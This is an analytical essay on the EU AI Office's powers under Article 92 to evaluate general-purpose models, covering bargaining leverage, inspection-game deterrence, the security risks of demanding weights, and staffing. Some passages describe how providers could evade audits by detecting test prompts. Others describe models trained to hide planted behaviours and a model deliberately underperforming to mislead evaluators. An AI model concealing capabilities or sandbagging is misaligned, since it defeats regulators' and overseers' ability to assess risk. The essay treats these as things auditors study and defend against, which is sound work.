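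Dialogue can encourage delay if it never produces a result. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which firms put off complying even when complying would benefit them, because delay saves money and negotiation may produce an easier deal. A provider could use a series of compliance dialogues to delay in the same way. The remedy in *Responsive Regulation* is to make delay expensive by moving up the pyramid, with more frequent inspections as well as heavier penalties.

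Providers also gain from a deal. Once the European Commission has made a provider's commitments to mitigate a systemic risk binding under Article 93, it can close the matter, and it must take such commitments into account when it sets a fine. This is roughly the promise of restraint that the bargaining model requires. But a promise to admit evaluators may not count as mitigation by itself, so the parties might have to attach it to a safety measure that the evaluators would check. The Commission can also reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or the AI model's systemic risks change significantly. Because AI models change every few months, a provider might reasonably be unsure how long the matter would stay closed.

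Hosted access is a good thing to bargain for because both sides can easily check whether the provider has delivered it. Schelling noted that parties often have to base an agreement on something observable, even if they care about something else. The Commission would notice if its evaluators couldn't log in, but it would struggle to enforce a promise to take safety seriously.

The Commission already bargains explicitly over some lesser burdens. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models will receive more trust, while those that don't can expect more requests for information. Meta is the best-known company that hasn't signed. The threat of more requests is modest, but the Commission can carry it out with little effort and is clearly able to understand the answers.

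Christoph also points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and then against several other platforms. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made platforms take compliance more seriously. If that is right, the AI Office may gain more by using its smaller powers promptly and visibly than by hinting at its largest one. However, the Commission had more staff and experience for that work, so the same moves by the AI Office might have less effect on companies.

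Concessions can also weaken once the threat behind them is gone. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries. The threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves, but control over their self-regulation was weak once they had avoided the legislation. Results in the two industries varied with their market incentives. The AI Office is in a better position than those legislators because its power stays in force after a provider concedes, though its attention may still move on to the next model.

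### Objections to governing by threat

Many lawyers dislike this way of governing even when it works. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends it in some circumstances but quotes the legal scholar Lars Noah, who called threats an "intractable problem" because such wide discretion is so hard to control. Brito (2014) replied to Wu that agencies often use informal pronouncements to avoid review and other checks on their power, and objected especially to threats that agencies cannot legally enforce. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, discusses officials who warn internet companies of stricter rules. These warnings are often private, so the public cannot examine them, and they can change a company's behaviour without anyone adopting a rule.

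If a provider agrees during a dialogue to two months of outside testing that no law requires, it has no formal decision to challenge, and the office publishes no reasoning. Its competitors don't know whether they are getting the same terms. The deal could also be too generous to the provider if the office doubted its own ability to evaluate the model, accepted a weak promise and closed the case.

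The office could also use the threat to obtain something unrelated to safety, such as a promise to invest in Europe. Schelling observed that this kind of extortion depends on attaching the threat to a legitimate negotiation, and that restricting the agenda gives some protection. Article 92 restricts the agenda of a formal request by requiring a legal basis and a purpose, but it sets no comparable requirement for informal talks. The EU treaties allow companies to challenge a decision for misuse of powers, which means using a power for a purpose other than the one for which the law granted it. But a company that conceded before any decision was made would have no decision to challenge.

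Wu replies that threats are easiest to justify when a technology is new and the facts are unclear and changing, and much harder to justify in a settled industry. Frontier AI is very unsettled, and a binding rule on exactly what access evaluators need might be out of date within a year. By the same reasoning, the AI Office should rely less on informal pressure as evaluation methods mature.

Some of the criticism also applies less to Article 92 than to other threats. In the unenforceable threats that Brito describes and the warnings of future rules that Álvarez Ugarte describes, officials go beyond existing law. The AI Office would be threatening to use a power and a fine that elected legislators approved. A provider that thinks the threat unlawful can refuse, and the Commission then has to issue a formal decision and defend it in court. This protects Alphabet better than it protects a start-up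 that cannot afford the case.

The objection to secrecy is harder to answer, because nothing in Article 92 requires the office to publish what it obtains in a dialogue. A binding commitment at least takes a formal decision, which later officials can find and enforce. Publishing the terms would also make future threats more believable, because other providers could see that the office had been firm. But a provider may concede less if it knows that other governments will read the terms and ask for the same.

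## The case that the powers deter false reporting and neglect

Suppose a provider tests a new model twice to see whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The first run goes badly, the second goes better, and the safety report mentions only the second. If the AI Office then asked to run the test itself, the provider would worry more about the result than about its engineers' time or the risk of a leak. Deterrence differs from leverage because it relies on this fear of what an inspection would find. It can work before any inspection, because the provider may report both runs, or fix the model, in case somebody checks.

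A provider with nothing to hide may still concede a lot to avoid an inspection, but it has no wrongdoing to deter. Deterrence also depends more on the agency's skill than bargaining leverage does, because the Commission can punish a false report only if someone discovers that it is false.

### The inspection game

Game theorists began serious work on this problem in the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of how to verify disarmament. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following rules it might gain by breaking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses in arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance, and treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The extension is needed because a company under inspection, unlike a drug in a clinical trial,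 may try to defeat the test by choosing whichever violation is hardest to spot.

For an AI provider, the chance of being caught has two parts: i, the chance that the AI Office inspects, and d, the chance that an inspection detects the fault. If F is again the penalty and g the gain from misreporting, a provider that cares only about money will report truthfully if

i × d × F ≥ g

Suppose a misleading report lets the provider release a model early and earn an extra €20 million. The penalty is €300 million, the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and the chance of inspection is 0.2. The expected penalty is 0.2 × d × €300 million, or €60 million × d. To match the €20 million gain, d must be at least one third.

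More frequent inspections can make up for weak ones, but only to a point. If d is 5 percent, the expected penalty is €15 million even when an inspection is certain, so misreporting is still profitable. If d is zero, inspections deter no one, however frequent they are.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses a slightly different condition, in which a cheat who gets caught loses the gain and also pays the penalty. With the same numbers, d has to exceed about 31 percent instead of 33. The 33 percent threshold probably fits an early release better, because the provider will have earned the money before the evaluators arrive.

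The penalty can also be more than a fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether a company has made its AI model forget data it was supposed to delete. In the paper, a company that fails the audit pays a fine and loses some of the model's performance when it has to correct the problem. A provider forced to retrain or withdraw a model would face a similar loss, which would raise F and lower the d that the office needs.

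The chance of inspection, i, depends partly on d, because inspectors check when they expect to catch someone. Avenhaus gives the example of Munich's public transport, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. With very few inspectors, many passengers would travel without paying, and if inspectors checked everyone, nobody would dodge the fare and there would be no fines to collect. In equilibrium, the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, so dodging saves nothing on average. An AI Office that expected to learn little from an evaluation would have less reason to start one, so a low d would tend to reduce i.

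Large fines alone may not deter false reporting and neglect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses the "paradox of penalties", a result from simple inspection games in which a higher penalty leads the inspector to check less often and leaves the amount of cheating unchanged. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but they also reduced cheating more than the theory predicts. The AI Act's fines therefore probably help, though less than their size suggests if the AI Office relies on them instead of inspecting.

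False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make honesty less rewarding. Suppose evaluators wrongly accuse an honest provider in one inspection out of ten, and clearing its name costs the provider €150 million in delays and lost sales. The provider then expects to lose €15 million per inspection, and the required d in the earlier example rises from 33 to about 38 percent. Evaluators who compensate for limited skill by treating every odd result as suspicious would make false alarms more common.

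Avenhaus shows that an inspector can do better by announcing a policy in advance, if the other side believes it. In the game with false alarms, some cheating always remains if the two sides choose independently, but a credible announcement can make legal behaviour the other side's best choice. If the AI Office could commit to inspecting every important model each year, i would be 1 and, ignoring false alarms, d would need to be only about 7 percent. But Article 92 lets the office decide case by case, so providers would have to trust its promise.

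Repeated inspections also help if each one is a new chance to catch a fault. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls every year and spots a faulty one 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32 percent in one audit and 69 percent over three. But an office that has no method for finding a certain kind of fault will miss it every year.

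### What a small staff could detect

Some faults need much less skill to detect than others, so d varies a lot between them.

Checking whether customers get the model described in the documentation is probably the least demanding check. A provider might swap in a cheaper model, or one that skipped the last round of safety training. *API-TAIL* describes a way to catch this using a reference copy of the weights. The auditor sends ordinary prompts to the service and uses the reference copy to calculate how unlikely each answer would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for legitimate differences in settings, the auditor counts the answers that are still too unlikely.

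In the *API-TAIL* (2026) experiments, a substitute model gave one answer in ten. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7 percent of the time. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor. At that price an office could check everyone, so the probability of inspection, i, would be close to 1. With the probability of detection, d, at 69 percent, a penalty of €29 million would outweigh a €20 million gain.

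This use of weights doesn't require anyone to interpret them. However, the experiments used open models with around 30 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models would need far more hardware. Under hosted access, the provider would also run the reference copy, so the office would have to trust the company it was checking. In the setting closest to normal use, the test never detected the previous release of one model, served from the developer's own platform, when that release wrote a tenth of the answers. When it wrote a quarter of them, the test detected it only 7 percent of the time. A developer that wanted to hide a swap would probably choose such a close relative.

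*KBF* (2026) describes a test that doesn't require the weights. It compares a suspect service's answers to specially chosen questions with those of an official service, and it caught all 155 substitutions tried across 16 services without a false alarm. The test suits an auditor checking a reseller, but if a developer runs both services, the AI Office would need reference answers it trusted, perhaps recorded during its own evaluation.

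Providers can try to evade such tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that recognises benchmark questions and sends only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests. They also found that classifiers reading only a model's text did no better than chance at telling an original model from a compressed version. Evaluators would do best to send varied, ordinary-looking prompts from normal customer accounts and compare the answers with those from the official evaluation.

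Checking whether a claimed safeguard exists takes a little more skill. If a safety report describes a filter that screens every request for help with weapons, someone who can read the source code and inspect the hosting infrastructure can see whether the filter exists and is switched on for all customers. This is mostly ordinary software auditing, and it would catch a common kind of neglect, in which a company builds a safeguard and later turns it off because it slows the service down. Finding out whether the filter would stop a determined attacker is much harder.

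To reproduce reported test results, evaluators need the same model version, prompts and tools, and enough computing power. They also need to know how much results can differ between two properly conducted runs. They should be able to detect an invented score, but it would be much harder to tell from the model alone that a provider had run a test five times and reported the best result. The original logs would help, and the Commission can request them in writing.

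Compulsory evaluations have an advantage over voluntary ones in deterring false reporting and neglect. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A provider that knows which tests an outsider will repeat, and when, can prepare for those and neglect the rest. Under Article 92, the Commission decides what access to require and sets the deadline.

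Finding a hidden tendency in the weights takes the most skill. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers planted behaviours in models, trained the models not to disclose them, and set an AI agent to find them with various tools. The agent's average success rate ranged from 22 to 51 percent, depending on how the researchers trained the model. Tools that read the model's activations did worse than the best tools that worked only through prompts. If the office matched these results, it would pass the one-third threshold for some hidden behaviours and miss it for others.

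Access to more kinds of material can help more than deeper access to the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that looked for signs that someone had retrained a model for harmful purposes. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the agent caught 1.4 percent of the attacks when it could only question the models, 23 percent with the training data alone, and 56 percent with all its tools, although some combinations of tools did worse than smaller ones. The implementing regulation's list of what the Commission may ask a provider to open does not mention training data, but the list is open-ended.

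Even a successful search may not lead to a fine, because the Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The weights may show that a model hides an ability, but not whether anyone at the company knew. A provider could say that it was unaware of the ability. That excuse is much weaker if a simple, well-known test would have revealed the problem, so simple tests may deter neglect better than sophisticated ones.

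A small office could therefore plausibly deter model swaps, missing safeguards and invented test results. But providers might respond by breaking the rules where it cannot look. Avenhaus notes that inspectors who divide their work between areas must put the most effort where violations are most profitable, and that violations still concentrate there. If providers gain the most by concealing a model's dangerous tendencies, and the office is worst at finding those tendencies, good checks elsewhere will not help much.

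### Evidence from American paper mills

The best field evidence on whether enforcement deters companies comes from pollution control. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States, using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report each month how much of two common pollutants they released into rivers and lakes. Regulators in 23 jurisdictions inspected each mill about once a year. They recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

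Shimshack and Ward compared each mill's compliance after fines with the compliance their statistical model predicted without fines. They controlled for factors such as mill size, season and regulators' tendency to inspect the worst polluters. An additional fine cut the violation rate across a state by about two thirds in the following year. Most of this reduction came from the regulator's reputation, since the other mills in the state improved almost as much as the fined mill. Reputation alone cut violations by about 64 percent in the first year and 27 percent in the second.

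Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an extra fine. These results would be discouraging for an AI Office that relied on letters and dialogue, although AI companies may respond more to a warning than paper mills did, because the regulator can take their products off the market.

Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the empirical literature, most of it American, and also found consistent evidence that enforcement reduces later violations, both at the targeted company and at others. Enforcement also reduces pollution itself, so the improvement goes beyond paperwork. An earlier review, Shimshack's *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (2007), found suggestive evidence that a regulator's reputation fades over time and has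 limited reach.

The mills are a good comparison for how companies learn from one another's punishment, but the study tells us little about d. A mill committed a violation when a figure in its own monthly report exceeded the limit in its permit, so the regulator usually knew about it already. Mills were unsure whether the regulator would act, and a fine showed them that it would. With an AI model, the Commission may be willing to punish a fault but fail to find it.

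Magat and Viscusi's *Effectiveness of the EPA's Regulatory Enforcement* (1990) described the monitoring of these mills as among the most thorough of any health, safety or environmental agency. The small effect of an extra inspection therefore makes sense, since regulators already relied mainly on the monthly reports to detect violations. An inspection could matter much more where the regulator has no reliable reports, provided the inspectors know what to look for.

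Shimshack and Ward expected that mills understating their pollution would report more of it in months when an inspector was present, but they found only a small and statistically insignificant difference. This test would have missed false reporting by a mill that cleaned up for the visit, and inspectors had to discuss their plans with management beforehand. The reports may well have been honest, but employees who lied risked prison, and that threat could explain honest reporting as well as the inspections could.

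Alm and Shimshack's *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a review that also covers tax and workplace safety, finds that traditional enforcement has important effects but cannot fully explain how companies behave. Shimshack cites a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28 percent higher than those who did not. Some neglect at AI companies may also come from not knowing the rules, especially at small companies where nobody has read the guidance.

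### If providers overestimate the office

A provider may overestimate d, because it knows roughly how many people work at the AI Office but not how good they are or who is helping them. The European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission appoint members of its scientific panel as evaluators without an open call, so it could strengthen a team quickly. A cautious provider might behave as though d were 50 percent when it was really 10 percent.

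This kind of deterrence takes almost no resources to maintain, but an inspection can destroy it. Suppose a provider thinks the office is equally likely to be skilled, with a d of 80 percent, or weak, with a d of 10 percent. It therefore estimates d at 45 percent, above the one-third threshold in the earlier example, and reports honestly. The office inspects and finds nothing, but a month later the provider discovers a serious mistake in its report that the evaluators missed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the office is skilled falls from 50 to about 18 percent, and the provider's estimate of d falls to about 23 percent. That is below the threshold, so the provider now expects to gain by misreporting next time.

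Other providers wouldn't necessarily hear that one of them got away with a mistake, since that provider has every reason to keep quiet. But evaluators reveal a lot about their skill through the questions they ask, and some will eventually take jobs in the industry. Making a provider disable its logs may also help preserve the deterrent, because the provider then can't see how clumsily the evaluators searched.

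Shimshack and Ward assumed that mills lower their expectations of punishment when violations go unpunished, and that they give more weight to recent events. The effect of a fine declined after the first year, which is consistent with those assumptions. A reputation for technical skill would probably also fade if the office never caught anyone.

Providers could also underestimate what the office can detect. A company that reads about a 36-person evaluation unit may assume that the office can detect nothing, even though a handful of engineers could run a substitution test or look for a missing filter. The office could correct that impression by catching a provider with one of these simple checks and publishing the result. If an employee's tip led the office to a well-hidden fault and it kept the source confidential, other companies might assume the evaluators had found the fault themselves.

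## The case that demanding weights costs more than it yields

Once a stolen copy of a model's weights reaches the internet, nobody can get it back, and the company that made the model has no way to switch it off. If the AI Office took a copy and that copy leaked, the office would have helped to create the kind of systemic risk it exists to prevent, and it might not have been able to extract the information it wanted from the weights.

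Industry groups made this argument, among others, in April 2026, when the Commission consulted on its draft implementing regulation. The Business Software Alliance (BSA 2026) counts Microsoft and OpenAI among its members, and CCIA Europe (2026) represents computer, communications and internet companies. Both groups have an interest in fewer inspections, but the security argument should worry even a regulator with no sympathy for their members.

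### What the industry objected to

CCIA Europe and BSA both complained about the range of access in the draft, which already had the open-ended list that later appeared in the final regulation, including weights and employee-level access. CCIA Europe called this "unlimited" and wanted APIs to be the preferred method and model access of any kind to be a last resort. BSA objected that the draft had no test linking the depth of access to the purpose of the evaluation.

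PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, criticised the employee standard for a different reason, calling it inconsistent because it depends on the provider. Taken alone, the standard would let the Commission see more at a careless company than at one that denies most of its engineers access to the weights.

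BSA asked the Commission to remove third-party access to weights from the regulation. It argued that providers cannot keep the strict custody of their weights that regulators increasingly expect while also giving outsiders access. It also warned that governments with weaker security or less respect for the rule of law would cite the European example. Those governments could demand weights without a European precedent, but a company that had already given access in Europe would find it harder to refuse them.

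BSA also pointed out that the EU's voluntary code of practice lets providers offer evaluators API access, on-site testing or secure hardware instead of weights. The comparison is fair for routine testing but less persuasive for a compulsory investigation, which the Commission may open because it doubts what the provider has told it.

BSA's weakest request was to delete source code as well, which it said adds nothing of value. Inspectors have good uses for source code, and the Commission could not have removed it by editing a regulation because the Act itself names it.

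A more practical objection is that many providers run their models on other companies' computers, often on several clouds at once, and may have no right to let officials in. If a provider has published its weights, thousands of strangers may be running the model. BSA wanted the duty limited to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls, with a separate procedure for approaching hosting companies.

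Both associations also wanted stronger rights of defence. BSA asked for an oral hearing and an independent hearing officer, both standard in EU competition cases. CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, where the draft allowed as little as 14 days. AI & Partners complained that providers had no way to contest the terms of access before complying.

The last complaint matters most for weights because a court can reverse an unjustified fine but not a leak. A provider could ask the EU courts to suspend an access decision while they heard its case, and it would have a good argument that the harm was irreparable. But it would have to act within the Commission's deadline and persuade a judge that the danger was real.

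### What the Commission changed

The European Commission adopted the final regulation on 20 July. It revised many of the procedures but hardly reduced the access it could request.

| Issue | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Listed | Listed |
| Employee-level access | Listed | Listed |
| Link to the evaluation's purpose | No express test | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
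| Provider's logs | "Disable and remove" | "Disable" |
| Minimum time to answer findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Provider's objections to an expert | No formal procedure | Reasoned observations allowed |
| Experts' interests | No declaration required | Declaration required |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Those words removed |

The link to purpose is probably the change that helps providers most. "Appropriate" is weaker than the "necessary and proportionate" that BSA wanted, but another paragraph of the same article refers to the elements of the model "which are necessary" for the evaluation. A provider's lawyers would use that phrase to argue that the Commission may not ask for anything else.

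Some of the other concessions are weaker than they appear. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria. The Commission may invite a provider to suggest how to share real-time data, but need not do so.

CCIA Europe had worried that one expert might evaluate several competitors and pass secrets between them. The Commission must now consider an expert's previous appointments, although it can still appoint the same person again. It also extended the Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity to outside experts, which matters if they handle weights.

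BSA feared that a right to "modify" the system state would let officials alter a live service. The Commission kept "modify" but tied it to the state "during interaction with the model", which seems to describe an evaluator's own test session more than a live service. It did not limit infrastructure access to machines the provider controls, add an oral hearing or make the structured dialogue compulsory.

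The Commission also had supporters to satisfy. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) welcomed the list of access types and asked for stricter rules on experts. The Commission gave the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks, the declarations of interest and a power to dismiss experts who lose their independence, but no duty to publish summaries of evaluation findings.

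### Whether the Act covers weights

An implementing regulation fills in the details of a law and cannot change it. CCIA Europe's response used this principle to argue against the power to order interim measures. BSA said more generally that the list of access types went considerably further than Article 92. The same principle could be used to argue against demands for weights, on the grounds that legislators named source code, left out weights, and gave the Commission no authority to add them.

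The Court of Justice set out the limits on implementing measures in a dispute over EURES, a European network of employment services. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free legal archive, such a measure must serve the essential aims of the law and be necessary or appropriate for carrying it out. It must not amend or supplement the law, even on minor points. The European Parliament had objected, among other things, that the Commission was opening the network to private companies. The Court answered that nothing in the law reserved the work to public bodies, so the Commission was only providing detail.

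The Court was also generous in a 2023 case about the company behind OnlyFans. The company had been paying value added tax on its 20 percent share of what fans spent. British tax authorities wanted tax on the whole amount under an implementing rule that generally presumed that platforms were the supplier. The company argued that the rule fundamentally changed who owed the tax and was practically impossible to rebut. According to a digest by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the judges held that the rule merely clarified existing law.

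Providers would have a better argument from the Act itself. The European Commission's *Annex VII* reproduces the rules for notified bodies, the organisations that certify certain high-risk AI systems. These bodies can examine a trained model, "including its relevant parameters", but only after exhausting all other reasonable means. Weights are parameters, so the legislators knew how to grant access to them and attached strict conditions when they did. A provider could argue that it would be odd for the Commission to have given itself the same access with fewer conditions through a procedural regulation.

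A provider could also cite the phrase "technical means and tools", which the rules on high-risk systems use to describe ways of reaching data remotely. On that reading, Article 92 lets the Commission choose how it accesses the model but does not let it demand the weights.

But source code isn't a channel either, and Article 92 lists it as an example of the permitted means and tools, so the phrase must be broader there. Article 92 also grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the weights are more obviously part of the model than the programs used to train it. The same article expressly mandates the European Commission to set the detailed arrangements and conditions for evaluations. The Commission probably has the better argument, at least for inspecting weights on the provider's machines.

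The rule on logs looks more vulnerable. BSA says it has no textual basis in Article 92, and switching off a company's security records is hard to describe as a means of access. The Commission would have to defend the rule as one of the "conditions for the evaluations".

A provider that persuaded a court to strike the word "weights" from the regulation could still lose, because the Commission could issue a new decision relying directly on Article 92. The court would then have to interpret the same general words. The Future of Life Institute argues that the list provides legal certainty and reduces the risk of long court battles over access.

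### One more copy to steal

Transferring weights to a regulator means they can be stolen from two places. BSA notes that both states and organised criminals want model weights, and cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND that catalogued 38 distinct ways of attacking their security. An AI company can spend heavily on defending its own systems and still lose the weights if the regulator's systems are easier to break into.

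The risk a second copy adds depends on how long the regulator keeps it. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the provider and the same chance of stealing them from the Commission. Keeping two copies all year raises the total risk to about 4 percent. If the Commission deletes its copy after four weeks, the added risk is only about 0.15 percentage points. The figure could be higher if news of the transfer attracted attackers, but keeping the copy for a few weeks is still much safer than keeping it permanently.

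Attackers breached the Commission's cloud systems while the consultation was open. CERT-EU's *European Commission cloud breach* (2026), from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, reports that on 19 March they obtained a secret key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts. They used a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that the Commission had received through normal software updates. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts five days later. By then the attackers had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, which another group published on 28 March. Bloomberg Government's *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) noted that a different incident may have exposed staff details months earlier.

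This breach is limited evidence about how the Commission would protect weights. The account supported public websites, and nobody would sensibly put a frontier model on the same infrastructure. The Commission also said that its internal systems were unaffected. Still, the attackers got in through a security tool, and a secure evaluation room would also depend on outside software. The key had management rights over other Commission accounts too, although CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into them.

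A large model's size gives it some protection. At two bytes per parameter, 92 gigabytes would hold a model with about 46 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Unusual network traffic was one of the signs that alerted the Commission in March, and a theft eleven times as large should be easier to notice, though that helps only if somebody is watching and can stop it in time.

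The security objection applies to closed models and to unreleased versions of open ones, such as a version without safety training. It doesn't apply to weights the provider has already published, because the Commission can download a copy like anyone else, and a leak of that copy would harm nobody.

### How the danger weakens the threat

A regulator's poor security makes its threat to demand weights less believable, even though it also gives companies a strong reason to offer concessions to keep their weights away from it. If the weights leaked, the public would face the misuse, and the officials who had ordered the transfer would get much of the blame. A provider that knows this will doubt that they would go through with it.

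Let q be the chance that the Commission's copy leaks. Suppose a leak would cost the provider €20 billion and the public €10 billion, and that the Commission values what it would learn, plus its reputation for firmness, at €50 million. If it takes the public's losses fully into account, it will demand a copy only if

q × €10 billion < €50 million

so q must be below 0.5 percent. At 0.1 percent, the provider expects to lose €20 million from a leak and should believe the threat. At 0.5 percent, its expected loss rises to €100 million. At 1 percent the loss would be €200 million, but the provider can stop worrying, because the Commission would be foolish to take the copy.

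The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Worse security makes companies fear a transfer more, but past some point they stop believing the threat. An agency past that point would gain leverage by improving its security, even though companies would then fear a transfer less. Better analysts would also help, because the more the Commission could learn from a copy, the more risk it could justify.

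The option of refusing makes this worse for the Commission. As in the earlier bargaining model, a provider can pay the fine for refusing instead of handing over its weights, so the fine limits the pressure on it, however many billions a leak would cost it. The Commission must still weigh the public's losses from a leak, which have no such limit.

Officials might care less about a leak than the formula assumes. But a safety regulator can hardly cultivate a reckless image, even if one helps in some negotiations, and the law gives providers a way to exploit it. CCIA Europe points out that authorities must have adequate cybersecurity for the sensitive information they obtain. If the Commission could not store the weights securely, a provider could argue that the transfer was unlawful. An American provider might also have to check whether the US export directive of June 2026 allowed it to send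 them.

Other burdens of an inspection, such as lost engineering time and a delayed launch, fall almost entirely on the provider, so the Commission can threaten to impose them without endangering the public.

### Whether hosted access solves the problem

Industry groups lean towards hosted access. BSA suggested controlled APIs with audit trails, joint testing and secure environments that leave the weights in the developer's custody. CCIA Europe also mentioned controlled evaluation environments. Since the final regulation does not require developers to hand over a copy, industry and regulators are closer than they sound.

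Disagreement remains over what evaluators should be able to do. BSA says access to weights lets people retrain a model, which it considers far more than an assessment requires. But evaluators have good reason to retrain a model, and they can do it on the provider's servers. BSA's security argument is a good reason to keep the weights there, but it does little to justify limiting the tests.

Supporters of the power also sometimes overstate what weights are needed for. The Future of Life Institute cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent testing organisation, which warned that its methods could miss a model deliberately underperforming. The institute adds that evaluators could not have detected this without access to the model's internal reasoning. This supports giving evaluators more than basic API access, but a provider can often show them a model's written reasoning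 without giving them access to the weights.

Hosted access avoids the extra copy and so removes most of the danger of a leak. Some risk remains because an attacker who stole an evaluator's login details might get the same deep access. If the Commission had made the provider disable its logs, the provider might not notice the intruder. CCIA Europe warned that disabling logs could conflict with a provider's duty to protect a systemic-risk model. BSA's suggestion of a jointly agreed logging protocol seems sensible, as long as the provider can't use the records to learn what the evaluators are testing.

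When a model runs in another company's cloud, its provider can usually put a separate copy on machines the provider controls, so officials need not enter the other company's data centre or access the live service. But if the Commission suspected that customers were getting a different model from that copy, it would have good reason to want its own reference copy.

A power to demand only hosted access also provides less bargaining leverage. In the earlier example, informal access cost the provider €5 million and a formal demand for weights cost €200 million, so even a 2.5 percent chance of the demand was enough to make it cooperate. A formal demand for hosted access might cost only €10 million, mostly in lawyers' fees and disruption. The provider would then agree to informal access only if it thought a formal demand was more than 50 percent likely.

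That is a much higher threshold, but the AI Office has a better chance of meeting it with a demand it would be willing to enforce. It could insist on hosted access whenever a provider refused an informal request, without putting a closed model at risk each time. The provider would then worry mainly about what the evaluators might find.

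## Whether the AI Office can analyse what it may demand

How much a provider has to fear from an evaluation depends on how many evaluators the AI Office has and what they know. In the summer of 2026, about 40 people worked in its safety unit, which evaluates models. That is enough people to question companies closely and test models through an API, but too few to study the internals of many models a year. For that, the office would have to borrow experts, and many of the best ones work for the companies it supervises.

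### How many people work on models

Published figures for the office's staff range from 36 to more than 140, mainly because they count different groups. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave the largest figure when answering a question from the Polish MEP Piotr Müller in the months before the powers took effect. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, she said the office employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them were in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

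Many of the other hundred have little to do with supervising models. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good". Most of the enforcement falls to the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance. At the end of July, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put their combined staff at 71. If the safety unit had 36 people, as Stan reported that week, the compliance unit had 35. Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit would leave about 30 in compliance. The two counts of the safety unit may come from different dates or treat temporary staff differently, but the difference is small. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times also gave a figure of about 40 in late September and found that the office was still building the expertise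 it needs for enforcement.

In May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work in June. But European Business Review reported about 85 in early 2025, and data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* reported just over 100 a year after the launch. The office seems to have taken about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its launch.

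Enforcement staff grew faster than the rest. European Business Review counted about 30 people working on the AI Act in early 2025. By July 2026 there were 71. Reports differ on when more will arrive. On 31 July, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract positions in both units and expected about 40 posts to open during 2027. If these are the same posts, as the similar numbers suggest, few of the 38 had started work when the powers took effect.

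MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described a plan to recruit 53 more people to help centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision. Much of that work concerns finished AI systems, so the recruits might never look at a model's weights.

Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Another 40 posts would take the two units from 71 people to about 111 at the end of 2027, and at a similar pace they could reach 160 by 2030. But the compliance unit also works on other parts of the Act, so the starting number for general-purpose models is lower than 71. The safety unit alone would have to quadruple its staff to reach 160. In December 2024, the German MEP Axel Voss asked for at least 200 people across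 the two units.

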